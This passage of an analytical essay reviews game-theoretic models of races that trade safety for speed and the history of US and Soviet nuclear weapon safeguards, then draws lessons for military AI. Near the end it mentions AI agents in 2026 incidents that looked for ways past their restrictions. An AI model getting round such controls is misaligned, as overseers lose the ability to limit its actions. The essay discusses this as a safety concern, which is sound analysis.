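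Lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model. Bova and colleagues show how companies might lower enmity by pledging part of the winner's profits to good causes. If the winner gave away half the prize to causes that every competitor valued as much as its own victory, effective enmity would halve, and the leader in the first row of the table would double its safety to 0.4. They recognise that a winner might become powerful enough to break its pledge. That seems a bigger problem for governments, since no court could make a country with a decisive military advantage hand over half of it.

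The model leaves out enmity above 1, which would describe a government that prefers disaster to its rival's victory. It also assumes that each team makes a single decision, that teams equally willing to take risks differ only in skill, and that safety always slows a team down. Later work has relaxed most of these restrictions.

### When the side that is behind deploys first

In the Armstrong model, a narrow lead is more dangerous than a wide one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper about races between states, finds that a wider gap can be more dangerous. In its model, each state can deploy a technology now or wait to understand it better. A state that deploys can use its most powerful version or a weaker one that it understands better. Knowledge grows by chance, so a state that is behind may catch up.

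A government that is behind in a race may deploy inferior technology before it has caught up, and accept the danger, if its enmity towards the leader is high and the technology might work. It waits if enmity is moderate or the technology has little chance of working. Catching up would make it more careful, because with more knowledge it could get the same performance at lower risk. The leader may also hurry, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues give the example that if America had a new weapon, Britain would be unlikely to give up safety to match it, but Russia might.

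The two models differ because they make different assumptions about how knowledge affects safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, capability helps a team win, and a capable team is safe only if it gives up some of its advantage for safety. In Stafford and colleagues' model, learning more about a technology directly makes any given version of it safer. Both effects probably exist. A state with better engineers can build a more powerful cyber agent, and can also confine a less powerful one better.

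Stafford and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster harms mainly the state that deployed the technology, and found the same broad pattern. In that version, a state doesn't have to worry about a rival's accident, and the state that decides whether to take safety measures also bears the harm from a disaster. It may still neglect safety because losing the race would harm it too.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also shows that making a dangerous technology safer can backfire. In the opening example, a government that thinks disaster would be five times as bad as defeat chooses the careful path, which carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, over the fast path, which carries a 10 percent risk. If researchers then cut the fast path's risk to 3 percent, the government switches to it, and the chance of disaster rises from 1 percent to 3 percent.

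Making the most dangerous version safer still reduces the risk if governments are already deploying it, which is more likely when enmity is high. Safety research backfires when it leads a government to use a version it had been avoiding.

### What a small lead is worth

Research involves luck, so a weaker team sometimes finishes first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add this luck to the Armstrong model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They use a number called decisiveness, which measures how much a small performance advantage improves a state's chance of winning. With a performance lead of 0.2, a state wins about 55 percent of the time at decisiveness 1, 77 percent at 6, and 98 percent at 20. As decisiveness rises without limit, the model returns to the rule that safety equals lead divided by enmity.

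Races are usually more dangerous when the winner depends more on performance and less on luck, because states then have more to gain by cutting corners on safety. This result is firmest when states don't know each other's capabilities. When they do, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that risk is greater when performance alone decides the winner than when luck alone does.

So the danger depends a lot on how decisive a government expects the weapon to be. An army with slightly better targeting software than its enemy will seldom win a war because of it, so its officers can probably spend another month testing it. A government that expects the first superintelligence to end all military competition believes it is in an extremely decisive race, and it will skip safety measures accordingly, even if that belief is wrong.

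Emery-Xu and colleagues also qualify the earlier finding that knowledge of a rival is dangerous. A state that learns its rival's true capability may find that the two are far apart, so both can relax, or that they are close, so both have a reason to skimp on safety. The second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. In one of their examples, this happens above a decisiveness of about 6, where a performance lead of 0.2 gives a 77 percent chance of victory.

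The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of not knowing a rival's progress. Soviet leaders exaggerated theirs, the US Air Force believed them, and the United States rushed to build missiles of its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had forty intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The episode is good evidence that a mistaken belief about a rival can speed up an arms build-up. It is weaker evidence about safety, since a country can build more missiles without making each one less safe.

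### Racing, restraint and secrecy

Governments can watch each other and change course, which the models in which each side decides only once don't allow. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race in which both sides can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. The players are two firms that maximise profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

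Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is below 1. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

Suppose both firms start level with safety knowledge. If both race, each firm's profits grow at α − β until disaster strikes. If both hold their speed to *g*, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow at only *g*(α − β) but there is no risk. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to growth, and the firms pay for this with a continuing risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh summarise that risk as a single rate, the effective hazard. Joint pacing pays both firms at least as much as joint racing when:

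effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

With *g* = 0.5, α = 1.0 and β = 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If time is measured in years, a constant hazard of 0.10 means about a 9.5 percent chance of disaster each year.

If the hazard is below 0.10, permanent joint pacing from this starting point cannot last, because either firm would do better by breaking away. At 0.10 and above, pacing can last, but racing also remains an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing course alone) until the hazard passes (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.50 here, or about 39 percent a year. When both firms slow down, each recovers part of the growth it gives up because its rival has slowed too, whereas a leader that slows down alone recovers none. So when the risk is between roughly 10 and 39 percent a year, both firms would prefer a slower race but might still run the fast one because each expects the other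 to.

Governments seeking dominance may be in a worse position than these firms. The firms gain something when both advance, because α is larger than β. Governments that care only about their relative position gain almost nothing from advancing together, so β is close to α. The first threshold then falls towards zero, while the second stays at 0.50. Both governments would be better off slowing down at almost any level of risk, yet the race could still sustain itself. This goes beyond what Fudenberg and Koh claim, and it assumes that governments weigh gains and losses roughly as the firms do.

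Faster safety research helps in this model. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two thresholds fall from 0.10 and 0.50 to 0.04 and 0.20, because a side that waits for safety knowledge has a shorter wait. The finding that safety research can backfire applies to research that makes the fast path less dangerous, which can tempt a government to take it. The research here lets a careful government advance more quickly, which reduces the disadvantage of being careful.

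Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm whose new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. During this delay, the firm can race while its rival thinks both are pacing, and by the time the rival finds out, the firm has a lasting lead. With the values above, a constant hazard of 0.30 and a discount rate of 0.30, their formula implies that pacing can last only if the delay is no longer than 2.5 years. With a hazard of 0.15, the limit is about seven months. If the hazard is high enough, pacing can last whatever the delay, because the risk of disaster outweighs the benefit of a lead.

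Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that knowing a rival's capability can make a close race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that openness helps. These findings concern different uses of the information. A government that learns a rival is close behind may be tempted to cut corners, but if each government can catch the other cheating later, both can agree to wait. Armed forces hide their programmes more thoroughly than companies do, so a government may learn enough through espionage to be tempted to cut corners, but never get enough reliable information to support restraint.

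In all of these models, a competitor bears only part of the danger it creates, and it also wants to win. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two problems for three competing AI companies. In his illustrative scenario, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule.

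Gan then removes each problem in turn. The contest for the prize explains on average 65 percent of the extra risk if racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 44 percent if it carries a 25 percent chance. These shares are only as reliable as the scenario, because Gan set the strength of the contest at whatever level would make companies race as fast as he had assumed. Still, they suggest that making a competitor pay for all the harm it causes might not slow it down unless it also cares less about winning.

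### People in a laboratory race

Few researchers have tested these ideas on people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants for a simplified AI race. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

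Choosing unsafe development more often also raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses, that a higher maximum risk would make people play more safely and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60 percent, and unsafe choices were common in all three groups. Because the registered comparison covered only 60 and 90 percent, the result doesn't rule out a difference between a low risk and a high one.

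The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Most clearly, players tended to choose unsafe development when their opponent had just done so. In the fullest statistical models, an opponent's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8 or 1.9 in the baseline case. Players who chose unsafe development in the first round also tended to choose it more often later, although this link was weaker in the fullest model.

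Falling behind was also associated with more unsafe play, the finding that gives the paper its title, but the evidence for this is weaker. The effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models, and it appeared only when both players had just played safely. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were ahead played unsafely slightly more often, if anything. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, so someone needs to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on these patterns.

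An unsafe player in this experiment endangered only their own result, so the experiment did not directly test how people treat a catastrophe that would also destroy their opponent. It is relevant to cases where the owner is harmed, where the self-interest argument should be strongest, because the players who chose the danger were the ones who would suffer from it. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no measurable difference. Players in a short game are very different from a defence ministry, which has more time to think and more people whose job is to object.

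### Does safety always cost speed?

Nearly all of this work assumes that a safer system takes longer to build. If it doesn't, a government doesn't have to choose between safety and speed. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) states that following precautions takes time and effort, which makes the safe strategy slower and more expensive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise states that developing general AI is faster and easier without regard for safety.

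In the Armstrong model, the leading team chooses more safety when safety slows it down less. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. If it instead reduces speed by *k* units, a team's score becomes *c* − *ks*, and the same reasoning as before gives the leader a safety level of Δ/(*ke*), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and enmity (*e*) of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 when *k* is 1, 0.4 when *k* is 0.5, and 1 when *k* is 0.2. Halving *k* raises safety as much as halving enmity does, and it may be easier, since engineers can work on reducing *k* without anyone having to trust a rival. If safety improves performance, *k* is negative and every team chooses full safety to win.

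Some safeguards also make a military system more effective, such as the cyber agent's ability to recognize its target reliably. Stafford and colleagues accept that the most advantageous design for a state may also reduce some shared risks. They argue only that real trade-offs between advantage and safety are common enough to be worth studying. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards technologies where a team gains very little by taking risks.

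A safeguard can also improve a weapon and still delay it, as the skipped tests on the V-22 Osprey would have done. The improvement therefore removes the dilemma only if the government can accept the delay. A commander choosing between two finished weapons would take the tested one, but a minister might prefer an untested weapon this year to a tested one in two years, especially if a rival's weapon is due next year.

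Nobody needs to argue for the safeguards that help a government win, so people argue about the other ones. The race models may therefore describe these disputed safeguards fairly well but military safety in general poorly.

### Believing in a race can start one

These calculations all assume that governments know they are racing. Paul Scharre, who warned of a race to the bottom on testing, doubts that competition in military AI is an arms race. Scholars usually reserve the term for rivals that build up their forces or military budgets unusually fast in response to each other, and he argued in 2021 that spending on military AI was too small to qualify. He also sees AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a battleship, so there is no obvious finish line and no simple way to measure who is ahead.

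The point about budgets may not hold if budgets grow. Scharre's worry about belief would still apply, because leaders who think they are in a race may rush unfinished systems into service whether or not their rivals are doing the same. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Secrecy would also make it harder for either country to find out that the other was being careful.

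A change to the opening example shows how a mistaken belief that a rival is racing can come true. Suppose the government thinks its rival is taking its time. Careful development now gives it a 60 percent chance of finishing first, and fast development gives it 65 percent. Speed still adds 0.09*D* to the expected harm from disaster, but it reduces the expected harm from defeat by only 0.081*L*, so the government will choose it only if disaster would be less bad than defeat. A government that thinks disaster would be twice as bad will develop carefully. If an intelligence report then persuades it that the rival is racing, it will return to the original estimates of 40 percent for careful development and 60 percent for fast, and switch to fast development. Even if the report is mistaken, the rival's analysts will soon notice the change of pace and correctly report that the other side is racing,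 which could lead the rival to race too.

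## Nuclear weapons: which safeguards were adopted, and who resisted them

The United States and the Soviet Union spent more than forty years in a race much like the ones in these models, with high enmity, heavy secrecy and weapons that could destroy both sides. Most of the detailed evidence about safeguards is American, because the United States has declassified more of it. The US government fitted some safeguards within three years and put off others for more than twenty, although the same people were at risk throughout.

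### Always and never

Engineers call the basic requirement for an American nuclear weapon "always/never". According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason. "Never" rules out both accidental detonation, such as in a fire or a plane crash, and unauthorised use, such as by a thief, an ally or a disobedient officer.

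Some safeguards both prevent accidents and help keep weapons usable. An explosive that doesn't go off in a runway fire protects people nearby and the other bombers on the runway. Other safeguards prevent accidents but make the weapon less reliable, which gave officers some reason to distrust safety devices. The W47, a warhead for submarine missiles, had a wire of boron and cadmium in its core to absorb neutrons and prevent an accidental chain reaction. Arming the warhead meant pulling the wire out, but the wire tended to break after some time in storage. For a while, much of the submarine fleet carried warheads that probably would not have worked. Engineers at the Livermore laboratory tried for four years to fix the mechanism and failed, and the Navy had to replace every warhead.

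Opponents of the locks also had test figures to support their case. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes how US Strategic Command has the services test and report each year on the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry out every step needed to commit a weapon. A lock that slows crews down can lower that probability, but preventing an accident does not raise it.

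People inside the programme acknowledged the compromise between safety and usefulness. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes a 1959 study by Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the weapons' non-nuclear parts. The study described safety as a matter of "playing percentages", because an absolutely safe bomb would not be useful. In the same month, General Thomas Power, head of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, wrote that safety had to be balanced against reliability and quick reaction.

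### Two safeguards that asked nothing of the crews

The core of a nuclear weapon sits inside a shell of conventional explosive. To produce a nuclear explosion, the shell has to go off at several points almost simultaneously to squeeze the core evenly. A weapon is one-point safe if an explosion that starts at a single point, as it might in a crash, blows the weapon apart with almost no nuclear yield. The American standard allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that such an explosion produces a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT.

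Early bombs hardly needed safeguards against accidental nuclear detonation, because crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule until they armed the bomb. In the late 1950s the military began to deploy sealed-pit weapons, which had the material built in and were ready for immediate use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the remaining risk of an accidental detonation "negligible", and a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that it approached zero. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for building the weapons, warned in 1958 that a crash could still scatter plutonium well beyond the area of the blast.

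According to the National Security Archive, one-point safety was becoming established by 1959. But designers set the acceptable limit separately for each weapon until 1968, when the government adopted a uniform one. The delay seems to have come from loose standards, not from resistance by the armed forces, who had little reason to object because a one-point-safe bomb flies and arms like any other.

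Environmental sensing devices spread even faster. A missile warhead with one cannot arm until its sensors have registered the acceleration of a launch, then free fall, then the deceleration of re-entry, so a thief would have to steal the missile too. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001), Stevens, who led Sandia's first nuclear safety department, dates the arrival of the devices to 1958 and their installation in existing weapons to 1959–61. The services were rushing to deploy missiles in those years, so a shortage of time does not by itself explain the long delays elsewhere. The sensors required no code and no extra step from the crew, which probably helped their adoption.

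### The coded lock

Permissive action links (PALs) met much more resistance. Around 1960, a group from Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected American weapons assigned to allied forces in Europe. On one runway they found an allied fighter-bomber loaded with nuclear weapons and ready to take off, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist in the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

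Agnew then took an early coded switch to Washington. It blocked the circuits that armed the weapon until two custodians entered a four-digit code, of which each knew half. The switch then took between thirty seconds and two and a half minutes to unlock. The committee liked it, but the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marines and Joint Chiefs all opposed it. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and that the weapons in Europe were already safe enough. Jack Howard, who demonstrated a prototype for Sandia, remembered officers telling him that the switch was interesting but solved a problem they didn't have.

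President Kennedy overruled them in June 1962. His order, which OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* reproduces in part, committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those in American hands. By March 1963 the project had the highest national priority, according to The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*. The project's supporters renamed the locks from "prescribed" to "permissive" action links, hoping the military would find the new name less offensive.

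The military eventually found a use for the locks, called PALs. In a crisis, it could spread weapons out so that an enemy could not destroy or capture them all at once, while headquarters kept the codes. But when two NATO allies, presumably Greece and Turkey, quarrelled in 1974, the Secretary of Defense learned that many battlefield weapons still had no PALs and that some of the allied commanders involved wanted to get hold of the weapons. Full coverage took another two years, and many of the locks were primitive. In 1981, nineteen years after Kennedy's order, mechanical combination locks still guarded about half of the US nuclear weapons in Europe. Newer PALs were electronic and could disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses.

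The Navy avoided PALs on its submarines. It could argue that nobody was likely to capture a submarine, that no foreigners had custody of its weapons, and that a submerged crew might not receive a code. Instead, firing the missiles required several keys and the cooperation of much of the crew.

Britain made similar arguments and used coded locks even less. The locks guarded American weapons supplied to British forces in Germany, but the BBC reported in 2007 that the Royal Air Force had armed its own bombs with a simple cylindrical key until it retired the last of them in 1998. British missile submarines can still fire without a code from London. In the 1960s the Royal Navy objected that a lock would imply that senior officers might disobey orders. That objection was largely about pride, but the worry about communications is more serious, because if firing required a code from London, an enemy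 that destroyed the city could also stop the submarines from firing.

Even a well-made lock on a nuclear weapon prevents unauthorised use only until someone sends out the code. War on the Rocks argues that the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike, because commanders need flexibility to fight and tight peacetime controls get in the way.

### Eight zeros

SAC resisted locks on its bombs for almost twenty years. Its handling of the Minuteman missile is more controversial. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later founded the disarmament movement Global Zero, claimed that the code for unlocking the missiles was 00000000 from 1962 to 1977. When Congress asked about this, the Air Force replied that no such code had ever "been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

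Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own technical manual. The edition in force in June 1973 has a picture of the launch panel with all eight switches at zero and labels this as their normal setting. The wartime checklist included turning the enabling switch but had no step for entering a different code. Blair added that he and thousands of other former crew members could confirm the zeros stayed in place during the firing procedure.

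The two statements may not conflict. Nobody has launched a Minuteman in war, so the Air Force could truthfully say that no crew had used the zeros to enable one for an attack, while leaving open whether a crew would have done so. Blair has the better evidence about what the procedure was. The manual and the checklist fit his account, and he says the Air Force's reply to Congress showed the later panel without mentioning that it had replaced an earlier one.

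In 1977, SAC removed the unlock code from the launch centres and arranged for higher command to send it with the order to fire. SAC's declassified history, quoted by Blair, explains that this compensated for a change in staffing. To save money, SAC wanted to employ fewer launch crews. The remaining officers would work more shifts, so SAC decided to let one of them sleep on duty, which weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other. F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button* confirms that the codes now come from outside the launch centres, from the National Security Agency and Strategic Command.

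The White House had been discussing a lock for Minuteman missiles since at least August 1963. The Air Force did not use one properly for fourteen years, despite the danger of a rogue launch that might have started a nuclear war, and then did so to reduce its wage bill.

### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Each was about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). As the plane broke up, cords pulled the safety pins out of one bomb, as they would have in a deliberate drop. Its parachute opened and it began its arming sequence. A switch that the crew had left on "safe" prevented an explosion. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, later wrote that three of the four safety devices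 had failed and that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

The other bomb's parachute did not open. When it hit the ground, the impact turned its safety switch to "armed", but also broke the contacts that the bomb needed to detonate. Engineers could see from this that a crash could arm the same kind of switch that had kept the first bomb from detonating. They also knew that similar switches had moved by accident in about thirty other incidents.

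In at least one case, a commander and the engineers wanted the same change for different reasons. In 1959 General Power complained about the cords that pulled the safety pins and proposed removing them, because he thought other arrangements would work better in operations. At Goldsboro those cords helped to start the arming sequence. Sandia's analysts recommended removing them quickly, and a programme to do so was already under way.

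SAC kept flying bombers with nuclear weapons around the clock. In January 1966 one collided with a tanker plane over Palomares in southern Spain and lost four bombs. The conventional explosive in two of them detonated and spread plutonium over the village. Another fell into the sea, and the Navy spent months looking for it. In January 1968 a bomber crashed near the American base at Thule in Greenland, and the explosive in all four of its bombs detonated. One-point safety worked both times, so there was no nuclear explosion, but Strauss's warning about plutonium had come true. The Pentagon ended the airborne alert only after Thule, seven years after Goldsboro (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

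Goldsboro probably came closest to a nuclear explosion, but the flights stopped only after the accidents in Spain and Greenland, which visibly contaminated foreign territory. Sandia had warned in a 1959 study that a public and diplomatic reaction to an accident could lead to a "disastrous curtailment" of military readiness. An accident that harmed other people could therefore also harm the weapons' owner if those people were able to protest. A government that would have accepted some risk to Spanish villagers may be less willing to accept losing access to Spain.

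### Twenty-two years to deal with the old bombs

Thule also led to better standards. Until then, a typical requirement allowed a one-in-a-million chance of an accidental nuclear detonation, but it was unclear whether this meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Stevens noticed that if it meant per weapon, an arsenal of 10,000 weapons carried a total risk of about one in a hundred. The 1968 standard allowed a one-in-a-billion chance over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million for each accident. The first limit cuts the total risk for 10,000 weapons in normal conditions to about one in 100,000.

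The accident record could not show that existing weapons met the standard. Fires had reached twenty-three weapons without setting off a nuclear explosion. But if the chance of a nuclear explosion were 12 percent for each weapon in a fire, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in twenty-three cases. Showing from accidents alone that the chance was below one in a million would take about three million fires without a nuclear explosion.

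Sandia's engineers therefore tried to design weapons that would fail in a predictable way. They burned and crushed components and found that a charred circuit board could start to conduct electricity, and that melted solder could reconnect a broken circuit. By 1972 they had a design called enhanced nuclear detonation safety. It puts the parts that fire the weapon behind an electrical barrier with two gates, called strong links. One gate opens only when it receives a signal that a fire or short circuit is very unlikely to produce, and the other opens only after the weapon follows the right flight path. If each gate has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in an accident, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is less than one in a million. Some parts that the weapon needs to detonate are weak links, designed to fail before the gates do.

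Around the same time, Sandia and Los Alamos recommended insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by fire or impact than the older kind. It would probably have prevented the plutonium contamination at Palomares. But it has less energy for its weight, so a warhead needs more of it.

New weapons got these features fairly quickly. The first bombs with the detonation-safety design entered service in 1976, and a bomb that also had insensitive explosive followed in 1979. The Air Force was willing to accept the new devices as long as they didn't require changes to its aircraft, extra work for crews or any Air Force money. New weapons couldn't enter the stockpile without the signature of Robert Peurifoy, who directed weapon development at Sandia, and he refused to sign for any that lacked the devices. Some submarine warheads still lacked insensitive explosive.

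In 1974 Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, formally recommended that the government modify or retire many of the older weapons. Donald Cotter, a former Sandia engineer who had become an official in Washington, replied that it was "our stockpile" and "we think it's safe". Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013) describes a long series of further studies, which officials could commission instead of acting. Sandia's own managers were often hostile too. Some worried that asking for changes would mean admitting that the laboratory had made mistakes.

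The Pentagon accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979, provided they didn't interfere with buying new weapons. In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear missiles caught fire in North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the missiles. The director of Livermore later told senators that if the wind had been different, the result could have been worse than Chernobyl. A programme to modify one of the most common bombs began in 1984 and ran out of money a year later.

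By one estimate, modifying the Air Force's two most widely used bombs would have cost $360 million. That was less than 4 percent of the $10 billion or more that the Air Force was then planning to spend on equipping B-52s with cruise missiles. If an accidental nuclear explosion in the United States would have done $100 billion of damage, an invented figure that is probably too low, the work would have paid for itself by lowering the chance of one by 0.36 percentage points. But the services would have had to give up new weapons to pay for the work, while people outside the services would have borne most of the damage from an explosion.

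Peurifoy finally succeeded by reaching a politician. In 1989 he got half an hour with Senator John Glenn, who took the matter to the Secretary of Energy, James Watkins. Gordon Moe, who had led a critical review of the programme, recalled that Watkins thought an accident would be very embarrassing for the president. Newspaper stories and congressional hearings followed. In 1990, sixteen years after the formal warning, the Secretary of Defense took the last seriously deficient weapon, a missile carried by bombers, off alert. The standard that the missile failed to meet was by then twenty-two years old.

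### Setting fire to the air, and Castle Bravo

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction across the planet. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had Hans Bethe and others check this possibility before the first test in July 1945.

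They compared how fast fusion would heat the gas with how fast fast-moving electrons would cool it by giving off radiation. If cooling is always faster, the reaction dies out. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). Nobody had measured the real rate of fusion, so they assumed a very high one, and found that cooling was still faster at every temperature they considered. At the worst point, at temperatures far beyond what any bomb of the time could produce in a large volume of air, cooling was only about 1.6 times as fast as heating. They concluded that a spreading reaction was unlikely. The United States had by then set off five nuclear explosions, but they still called for further work because the argument was complex and the experimental data were poor.

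The Manhattan Project's scientists appear to have accepted a physical margin under pessimistic assumptions. No document shows them agreeing on a tolerable probability of ending the world. The common claim that they accepted a risk of up to three in a million comes from a 1959 interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Bethe rejected the figure and said that there had never been any such chance.

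This is a favourable case for the self-interest argument. Everyone who could order the test would have died in the disaster, the check took a few physicists some time with pencil and paper, and the result did not require delaying the bomb. It would be stronger evidence if the check had found a danger and the project had stopped. The project also did the check itself, in secret, so no outsider could look for a reaction it had missed.

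On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test named Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about six megatons and got fifteen, because they had overlooked a reaction in the fuel. The fuel contained two kinds of lithium, and they had assumed that the more abundant kind, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. In the explosion, fast neutrons split the lithium-7 and produced tritium, which fed the fusion reaction.

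The Bravo prediction was wrong by a factor of 2.5, which is more than the 1.6 margin in the atmospheric calculation. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the Bravo figure was a best guess and the atmospheric one was a deliberately pessimistic bound. But the Bravo error came from an overlooked reaction, and pessimistic assumptions about known reactions don't protect against that.

Fallout from Bravo reached inhabited islands, American servicemen and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died that September. The United States enlarged the danger zone around the tests and continued the series. The yield of the next bomb, tested later in March, also far exceeded the prediction. The programme had checked its assumptions with great care when an error could have endangered the whole world, but at Bikini, where most of the people in danger were Marshall Islanders and fishermen, a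 large error delayed the tests only briefly.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike might kill them before they could order retaliation, so the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a command system that went into service in 1985. Public knowledge of it comes mainly from retired officers and designers, and David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) gives the fullest account. In a crisis, the leadership could switch the system on. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and communication with the leadership failed, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit the order to fire to the surviving missiles.

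According to Hoffman, designers considered a fully automatic version without the officers, but the leadership rejected it. The reasons are not well documented. The leadership may have feared that a machine could start a war by mistake, and Soviet officers had cause for that fear. In September 1983 a warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. Paul Scharre, speaking to Luisa Rodriguez, describes another Soviet system of the 1980s, VRYAN, which was meant to predict an American attack from signs such as the stocking of blood banks. KGB officers sent in worthless reports for it because they got credit for reporting.

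The Soviet Union gave up little by keeping people in the chain. The duty officers might hesitate, but retaliation from a bunker did not have to happen within minutes. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, argued that Perimeter even made peace safer, because a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait instead of firing at once. On that view, it served both halves of always/never. Perimeter is a good example of a government keeping human control over nuclear weapons for its own reasons, but it would be a stronger one if keeping that control had required the Soviet Union to give up something it badly wanted.

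### Who asked, who paid, and how far AI is similar

The delays line up better with the burden on the operator than with the size of the danger.

| Safeguard | Available | Adoption | Burden on the armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental sensing | 1958 | Existing weapons, 1959–61 | Almost none in use |
| One-point safety | Late 1950s | Uniform limit in 1968 | Almost none in use |
| Coded locks in Europe | About 1961 | Half still mechanical in 1981 | Delay, and dependence on a code |
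| Outside code for Minuteman | Under discussion by 1963 | 1977 | Dependence on a code, until it saved money |
| Enhanced detonation safety | 1972 | New bombs from 1976, last deficient weapon off alert in 1990 | Money for old weapons instead of new ones |
| Insensitive explosive | 1972 | Bombs from 1979, never on some submarine warheads | Extra weight |

Most demands for the burdensome safeguards came from presidents, a congressional committee and laboratory engineers, not from the military services that operated the weapons. The safeguards cost the services money, made the weapons heavier and added seconds to the time needed to use them. The services didn't want accidents either, but they thought about war every day and about accidents mainly after one had happened. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) describes a constant interest in safety "consistent with operational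 requirements", and for much of this history those requirements limited that interest.

The comparison suggests that armed forces would readily accept AI safeguards that work in the background. They would be much slower to accept an attack agent that stops unless headquarters keeps renewing its permission, because the enemy will try to cut communications. Supporters of this safeguard might do better to offer commanders something in return, as happened with PALs, which let commanders disperse their weapons. Commanders could send an agent that reliably stops when its permission expires on missions that would otherwise be too risky.

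AI is harder to safeguard in other ways. A capable agent may look for a way past a restriction, as the agents in the 2026 incidents did, whereas engineers could design PALs with only human intruders in mind. The nuclear programme also had many warnings, with more than a thousand American weapons involved in accidents or lesser incidents between 1950 and 1968. At Goldsboro, engineers could collect the parts and work out which steps towards an explosion had taken place. But the services did not tell Sandia's designers about many of the accidents, so much of this evidence was wasted.

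An AI system could fail for the first time in the situation its owner built it for. Scharre makes this point to Rodriguez about software that would warn of a surprise nuclear attack. Developers can test a self-driving car on real roads, but they can't test a warning system on real surprise attacks. If the system reports a 70 percent chance that an attack is under way, nobody can check whether such reports are right 70 percent of the time.

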